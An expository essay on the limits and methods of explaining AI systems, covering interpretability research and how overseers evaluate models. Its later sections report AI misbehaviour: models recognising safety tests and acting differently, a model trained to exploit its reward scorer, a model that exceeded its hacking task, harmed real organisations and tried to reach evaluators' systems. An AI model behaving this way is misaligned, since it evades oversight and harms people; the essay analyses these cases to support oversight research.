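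Suppose the bank's rule is parity with 40 exceptions. The word "parity" leaves out the exceptions. Identifying each one takes 10 bits, so a simple list of them adds 400 bits to the explanation. In the paper's experiments on a variety of models, adding such omitted parts made explanations much longer. By the same accounting, an explanation that uses GraphCast's cyclone feature has to include the autoencoder's 4.2 million numbers, because nobody can find the feature without them.

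Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the system performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough to understand. Write x for a question, y for the right answer, Q for the probability that the system gives that answer, and ℓ for the length of the explanation in bits. Then

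−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + constant

C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. An explanation counts as completely faithful if a program can use it to compute the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision.

The proof uses these probabilities to give each answer a code, with shorter codes for more likely answers. The right answer's code takes about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and this code together reconstruct the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that prints it. The remaining logarithm comes from the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

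Suppose an answer is 8,000 bits long, no program can shorten it, and the system gives it with probability 2^(−1,000). The explanation then needs about 7,000 bits, or 1,000 letters, which is less than a page. An explanation of one answer never needs to be much longer than the answer, because a program can always print the answer by quoting it. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the longest explanation needed for a single question. That could still be a few pages, while the weights of a large network take up billions of bits. The theorem shows that a faithful explanation must contain whatever information the system has about the answers that is not already in the questions, but not that it must be as long as the weights.

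Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao argues that no regulation can get unrestricted capability, understandable explanations and negligible error at once. Both conclusions assume that useful AI systems behave in complex ways, and nobody can measure that complexity directly. As evidence for it, Suzuki and Wang note that people could not get computers to generate text well until they built large language models.

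### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern explanations that reproduce a whole behaviour exactly or without the help of the original model. Overseers often have narrower questions, and the answers can be short however large the network is. For example, ECMWF built a minimum of zero into its weather network's rainfall forecasts, so the network will never forecast negative rain, whatever the values of its millions of parameters.

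*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* points out that an explanation of a single decision can also be much shorter if it may have a few exceptions. Suppose the bank refuses a loan only when exactly one of the ten answers is no. An applicant who answered yes to all ten gets the loan. "The bank almost always says yes" explains this decision and is right for 99% of the possible combinations of answers. An explanation without exceptions has to mention all ten answers, because changing any one of them would have led to a refusal. The short explanation is enough to estimate how many loans the bank will make, but it is useless to applicants the bank refuses.

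In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) concludes that no complete set of readable rules for a language model can exist, which is a much stronger claim than the theorems support. Cheng reasons that such a set would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers wrote in the 1980s from experts' if-then rules, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But the failure of the systems that people actually wrote is weak evidence against longer sets of rules, or against rules that researchers might extract from a trained network. Cheng also cites the complexity gap theorem, but it does not connect the errors of a short explanation with the abilities that people value. At least one valuable ability, addition, has a complete set of rules that schoolchildren learn.

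The theorems also don't show that real networks are close to the limit. The counting argument applies to rules picked at random, whereas engineers train networks on data full of regularities. A long list of weights may even have a very short description. AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself, so a program could in principle regenerate its weights exactly from the rules of chess, the training procedure and a few lines of code that reproduce the random choices used in training. This program would be far shorter than the weights, but nobody could learn how AlphaZero plays from reading it.

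A useful explanation must therefore also be quick to apply. *Explanation* (2023) defines one explanation as deeper than another if its program is shorter and runs faster.

### Grading an explanation by a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure explanations that includes the work of applying them. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have 8,320 parameters each and are right 99.92% of the time on average. They then tried to prove, with as little calculation as possible, how accurate each network is.

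The simplest proof of the network's accuracy runs it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. This takes about 140 trillion operations and requires no understanding of how the network works. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no calculation at all, but it tells us nothing. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still guarantees an accuracy well above 0%.

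When the researchers looked inside the networks, they found a simple method. A network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. Its output depends on a weighted average over the four inputs. Because of this, the researchers could show that a network must be right on an input with four different numbers if it is right on the related inputs with at most three. They had far fewer cases to check. More detailed use of the mechanism cut the work further, but the guarantee became weaker:

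| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the attention pattern to group those inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. They measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully. The count was about a billion for the longest proof in the table and about 16,000 and 8,000 for the other two. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally stronger for networks that followed the described attention pattern more closely.

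*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends the method for grading explanations of networks because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Sounding plausible is not enough, because whoever writes the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues used the method on networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation gave useful guarantees for many of the networks, while explanations from earlier papers gave none.

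The proofs compress the network's calculations and leave its parameters unchanged. The network has only 8,320 parameters, but the full record of its calculations on every possible input, called a trace, is 140 trillion operations long. The proof that guarantees 95.3% is about four million times shorter than the trace. Some interpretability researchers therefore argue that an explanation should compress the trace, and that its length should not be compared with that of the weights. The limit theorems do not rule out such compression, because the proof uses the original weights and does not have to replace them.

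The method has worked only on very small networks. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross points out that each additional number in the input multiplies the work of the simplest proof by the size of the vocabulary. With 20 numbers, that proof would have to check about 10³⁶ inputs, so any proof for a large language model would have to rely almost entirely on understanding how the model works.

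The main obstacle is noise, meaning small effects inside the network with no apparent pattern. If 10,000 random errors each add or subtract 1, their sum is typically around 100. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, a sum of 10,000, unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, this part of a network's behaviour resembles the bank's typical rule, which has no description much shorter than its table.

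Gross told Filan that he was advising projects to retrain networks so that they contain less noise. He was also trying to generate proofs almost automatically from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that read all of a network's layers together. He had not found an obstacle that would make proofs about larger networks impossible in principle. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the original work, discusses another approach, heuristic explanations, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*. A heuristic explanation would replace the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens, such as 100 in the example above. It could be much shorter than a proof, but it would not guarantee anything. An overseer who fears a rare disaster has reason to want the guarantee, because the errors might add up in that rare case.

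### Explanatory optimism and a proof that shrank

Many interpretability researchers hope that people can understand the important parts of a network even if its full description is long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this hope explanatory optimism and state it as a conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the strong version, people can understand everything important about how a suitable AI system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a network does but which nobody can translate into human terms.

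The conjecture comes from an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, so perhaps any general intelligence can understand any other of a comparable kind. One weakness of the analogy is that a person with enough paper can imitate a network by carrying out every step of its calculation, yet may still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the conjecture and leave open which kinds of intelligence are comparable.

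The limit theorems do not refute explanatory optimism, because they do not distinguish important behaviour from unimportant details. The conjecture could also be true without giving anyone a compact theory. A geneticist can understand what each of the 12,111 weights in the height score means and how to add them up, yet still have no short theory of height. There is little evidence for or against the conjecture when it comes to alien concepts. Four grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's chess ideas, but the researchers had kept only ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This filter would have removed any concepts too hard to teach that way before the grandmasters saw them.

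A recent mathematical proof shows why we should also be cautious about claims that an explanation has to be long. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. Tao called the proof "enormous" on the day it appeared and expected it to take some time to digest.

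According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of the proof's roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument took up 6.6% of it, and that the rest built the mathematical tools the argument needed. When they used software to look for code that the proof did not depend on, they could remove at most about 8%. That limit applied only to unused code, so the proof could still have been far from its shortest form.

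On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a per cent of the original. They had rewritten and reorganised it with Claude's help instead of trimming it. Jay reports that an ordinary computer that already has Lean's standard mathematical library can build the new version in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a high-end machine. Sernau's team also released a more readable edition with documentation for people. It has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the compact version, so the shortest explanation is not necessarily the easiest to understand.

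Five days earlier, the main evidence that the proof had to be so long was that nobody had shortened it. Part of the evidence that large networks need long explanations is similar: nobody has found short ones yet. But shortening a proof is easier in one way than explaining a network, because a new proof can reach the same conclusion by a different argument, while a faithful explanation has to match what the network itself computes.

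## Language models: how much has been explained, and what overseers might settle for

Researchers who try to explain how a large language model works have mostly had to do it one answer at a time.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other main layers, called MLP layers, process the information at each token. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing part of this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released in October 2024.

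### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a readable stand-in for the MLP layers. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activity. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much every active feature adds to later ones:

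contribution = a × w

Here a is the activity of the first feature and w is the strength of its connection to the second. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", while a "capital city" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to the same feature. They contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the "Austin" feature. Together, all the contributions form a graph from the words of the prompt to the next token.

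In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers also tested Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". They also found signs of planning. After the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

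The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, says the analysis takes a few hours of effort for a prompt of tens of words. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing of such reasoning still takes a lot of resources.

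Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers remove the parts that matter least. They measure what remains by a completeness score, roughly the share of the important influences that the graph accounts for. For one prompt that ended in an unfinished acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got these results:

| Items left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
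| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Longer graphs explain more, just as longer lists of genetic variants explain more about height. Each graph covers the choice of a single token and relies on features defined outside the graph. Defining each feature takes one list of numbers for reading a layer's input and at least another for writing its output. Even with only 1,000 numbers per list, 30 million features would take at least 60 billion numbers.

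### What the method misses

The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy. The researchers added the missing activity back into the graph as "error nodes", which influence later features but have no readable meaning. On a smaller research model, they also ran the stand-in without this correction. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only cases where the original had been right with less than 80% confidence.

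The errors can be worst where an overseer most needs an explanation. In one test, researchers asked Haiku for a program to find passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. Such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data.

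The graphs also treat attention as given. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention. The graphs leave out inactive features too, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why it invents a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive.

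Sparse autoencoders leave similar gaps. In 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark later found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. A linear formula applied to the original activity could predict about half of what the autoencoders missed. This half seemed to contain features that an autoencoder could still learn, while the other half may need a different kind of tool.

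### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

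They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. Among models that predicted code equally well, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones.

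The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, so the model closes the quotation with the same kind of mark. Without these nodes the model did the task badly, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

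A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives 0.05, so the model should close it with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long lists. This is the kind of understanding de Regt describes, because they could see a consequence of the mechanism before they ran the test.

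Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such networks ever to match the best models. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have a meaning of their own, a far larger share than in ordinary networks.

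### Turning activity into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words instead of graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives the list of numbers at one token in one layer and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. The score is

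FVE = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the activity)

A score of 0 means no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 means a perfect copy. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The texts helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

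They also used the method to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether any of the texts referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. When the researchers made the questions more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed about as common. These percentages are useful for comparisons but are not calibrated. In a blackmail scenario, the method even found fewer signs than appeared in the model's written reasoning.

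Some of the texts are false. One described a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the prompt. False claims about the prompt were common throughout training. Researchers can check those claims against the prompt, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that didn't.

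A stricter test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time with the new method, and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

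The other method, the Jacobian lens, appeared in July. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how it measures the effect of a layer's activity h on the activity of the last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The average is taken over a thousand texts, and over both the current token and later ones. Multiplying J by the activity at one token, then applying the model's output step, gives a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

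When the researchers suppressed the activity the lens can detect, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. This suggests that a small part of the activity carries much of the reasoning that overseers care about. But most of the model's features lie outside that part, and the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token.

### How much of the length comes from the tools?

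These explanations are long partly because of the methods used to produce them. With older, single-layer transcoders, the average path through a graph had 3.7 steps. Ameisen and colleagues' version, which can write to all later layers, cut this to 2.3. In one case it replaced a chain of seven Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. But the longer graph had shown features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the shorter one did not. If those features do reinforce each other in the model, the shorter explanation is less faithful. Anthropic extended the method to attention in July 2025, although Gao and colleagues point out that the extension usually does not produce simple attention circuits.

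The sparse networks show that a circuit's size also depends on how training happened to arrange the network. This helps someone who can build a different network, but it does not shorten the explanation of an existing one.

Even when a task is as simple as addition, the explanation of how a model does it may not be short. Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way children learn to. Some of its features narrow the sum to a rough range, others use the 6 and the 9 to identify the last digit as 5, and later features combine the two results. In the smaller research model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features until they checked them against every problem, which nobody can do for a concept such as refusal.

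Larger dictionaries of features do not necessarily help. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Grouping specific features under general ones might undo some of this splitting. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring explanations by both faithfulness and description length, which would let researchers compare methods on the same scale. The evidence so far shows that faithful explanations of language models are long with current tools, but it does not establish a minimum length. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

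### A full mechanistic account

Overseers have to decide what to ask for before anyone knows that minimum. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for an ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected very powerful AI within a few years and thought it unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how it works. He wanted something like a medical scan for AI models, which would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power.

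The best reason to look for a mechanism is that tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it. Knowing the mechanism can let people predict failures, as it did with the bracket circuit.

The main objection to seeking a full explanation of a language model is that it would be too long to read. If the explanation of a 10-terabyte model were as long as the model, it would fill about ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Compressed a hundredfold, it would still fill 100,000 copies, which would take 274 years to read at one a day. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared the ambition of explaining models fully. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the strongest form of that ambition probably dead. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel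 Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give robust guarantees.

Supporters can reply that the tools are young. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls incompleteness and poor scaling open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, though it also finds a clear gap between explaining a model and guaranteeing its safety. A full account would succeed if people could use it to predict how a model behaves in untested kinds of situations, and if whatever it left unexplained were too small to change those predictions. Amodei had a lower target, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and the 2026 auditing result is still far from that.

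### A short answer to one safety question

An overseer who only wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users may not need to know how it writes poetry. One guess, from an online discussion among researchers, is that an audit for deception would have to explain only 0.0001% of the network. For the 10-terabyte model, that would be about ten copies of *Moby-Dick*, which a team could read. To try this, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse network to match an ordinary one on a narrow set of cases, such as deception or refusal. They have already linked the two kinds of network in small models. When they changed the sparse model's record of an opening quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other type of mark.

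But the reassuring answer is a claim about the whole network, and finding one mechanism for deception does not rule out a second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers often cannot tell whether they have found the whole cause of a behaviour or one of several. It also describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one.

An overseer could answer that an incomplete detector is still useful if people know how often it misses. Sometimes the design can also prevent the problem, as when ECMWF built a minimum of zero into its rainfall forecasts, but nobody knows how to build in honesty that way. So this approach would succeed if the short answer came with a measured error rate that held up on forms of deception its designers had never seen, or with a proof that the rest of the network could not produce the behaviour.

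### Results on measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges its work by how useful it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The researchers now choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety problem, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. They design something more complicated only if those methods fail.

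The team had reason to change course, having reported in March 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers were studying signs that Claude Sonnet recognised when it was being tested. For this, simple steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods.

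*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard rewards whatever beats a low-effort alternative, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. The team responds by allowing exploratory work, but limiting its time and checking the results on a proxy task.

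Breeders made faster progress once they stopped looking for important genes and predicted from the whole genome, which supports the pragmatists. Their critics can point to weather forecasting, where the usual scores did not reveal that tiny errors grow too slowly in Pangu-Weather. A proxy task can likewise miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. A pragmatic method succeeds if it beats the simple alternatives on a task that predicts safety in use, and people have to check separately that the task does predict it.

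### Description at a higher level

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of work on mechanisms had produced little of practical use, and that complex systems seldom reduce to a few parts that a person can follow. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules of air, and overseers may likewise do better to study patterns across a whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for its overall trace in the network's activity. In a simple version, researchers collect the activity h from honest and dishonest answers and calculate

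v = average(h, honest) − average(h, dishonest)

The product v · h then gives a rough honesty score for any new answer, and adding v to the activity can make the model's answers more honest. The description is a single list of numbers, no matter how large the network is.

A network's weights are not interchangeable in the way a gas's molecules are, so a few averages may summarise the network badly. A score might also track something that accompanies honesty in the examples, such as a confident tone, just as the polygenic score for schooling partly reflects family background. Steering partly addresses this worry because it tests what the pattern does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added or subtracted a pattern for recognising tests, the signs of recognition in their texts rose or fell as expected. However, a pattern that changes tone and honesty together would pass a careless steering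 test.

This approach would succeed if overseers could use a few such quantities to predict and control behaviour in situations quite unlike those in which researchers found them, as forecasters use air pressure in every kind of weather. Overseers would then have something close to a compact theory of the behaviour without knowing the mechanism that produces it.

### Long explanations that AI systems read

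People could also accept that the explanation is very long and leave the reading to AI. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in capable models to produce enormous circuits, which people may need automated help to understand. Length would matter much less with an AI reader, because it could search the whole explanation and report only the parts relevant to an overseer's question. In the auditing test, AI agents already did the whole investigation, and another model graded their reports.

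But then overseers have to trust the network that writes the explanations. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, that network starts as a copy of the model under investigation, and it can describe reasoning that never took place. The explanations look short because a second copy of the model turns them back into numbers. Someone without that copy would need a far longer description.

People trust the Riemann proof, though it is too long to read, because a comparatively small program checked every line and the statement it proves is short enough for mathematicians to inspect. The nearest equivalent for language models is the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, which so far work only on very small networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using the rebuilt activity to check the claims in a text. Removing a true claim generally made the rebuilt activity less accurate than removing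 a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

People can still check samples. When two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand for signs that the model had recognised a test, they agreed with the AI grader on 97%. This supports the grader's reading of the explanations but doesn't show that the explanations are true. To test that, people can change the activity an explanation refers to and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation about the couplet and fed the difference back into Opus 4.6, the rhyme changed as intended about half of the time. AI readers will have succeeded when their important conclusions come with evidence that people, or a simple program they trust, can check without relying on the reader. Until then, a second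 AI system can check the first one's report, but two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes.

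## Which practices of the four fields carry over to overseeing AI

People trust a weather forecast or a predicted protein shape because somebody has checked many similar predictions against reality, even though no one can follow the whole calculation. AI developers can use the same kinds of checks, but each works only under certain conditions. One condition is that the system being studied does not recognise when it is being tested. Nobody had to state this in the older sciences because air, proteins and genomes easily meet it.

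### Systems that notice an evaluation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents its recent findings, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports one of them. In 96% of runs in a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

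A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily act on it. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines the record of each test and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records scored at least 6, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

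The error could be large. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share b of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share r of the tests, evaluators will observe

harm rate in tests = (1 − r) × b

With b = 1% and r = 96%, they would see a rate of 0.04%, 25 times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

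A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, with Anthropic's usual safeguards switched off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

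Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The reason could be improved training or the newer models' greater awareness of being tested. Meteorologists do not have this disagreement when a forecast score improves.

More realistic tests could help, but they can also do real damage. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its work once it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). But the more evaluators isolate a test, the less it resembles ordinary use, and the easier it may be for a model to recognise as a test.

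Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Engineers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Overseers can likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, provided they can detect harm when it happens.

### Blind tests with secret answers

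The protein contest CASP works because nobody outside a few laboratories knows the answers when modellers submit their predictions. AI developers more often use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that many people reuse. Once the questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether models had memorised a popular set of school mathematics problems by writing about a thousand new ones of the same style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, although the most capable models showed little sign of having memorised the old one. A developer may also have legitimate access to a benchmark's answers. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI, which had paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, had access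 to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI held back a separate set.

A developer can also raise its score by choosing what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will typically be 20 points too high.

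New questions solve most of these problems, and evaluators can ask about events that have not happened yet, as CASP in effect does. However, they may also have to protect the answers from the model, which CASP's organisers never had to do with a prediction program. AISI describes a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, but it did no damage.

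A blind test keeps the answers secret, but it doesn't hide the fact that it is a test. Blind tests therefore carry over well to measuring what a model can do, as long as it performs as well as it can. They are much weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is testing it.

### Daily scoring and rare harms

Weather forecasters predict the same quantities every day and soon learn whether they were right. AI systems produce even more cases, and developers can score some of them just as quickly, for example by checking whether a piece of code works. The practice of regularly checking results carries over with little change for common errors.

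Rare harms need far more data. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some value, evaluators need enough runs without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without that failure, and the runs must resemble real use.

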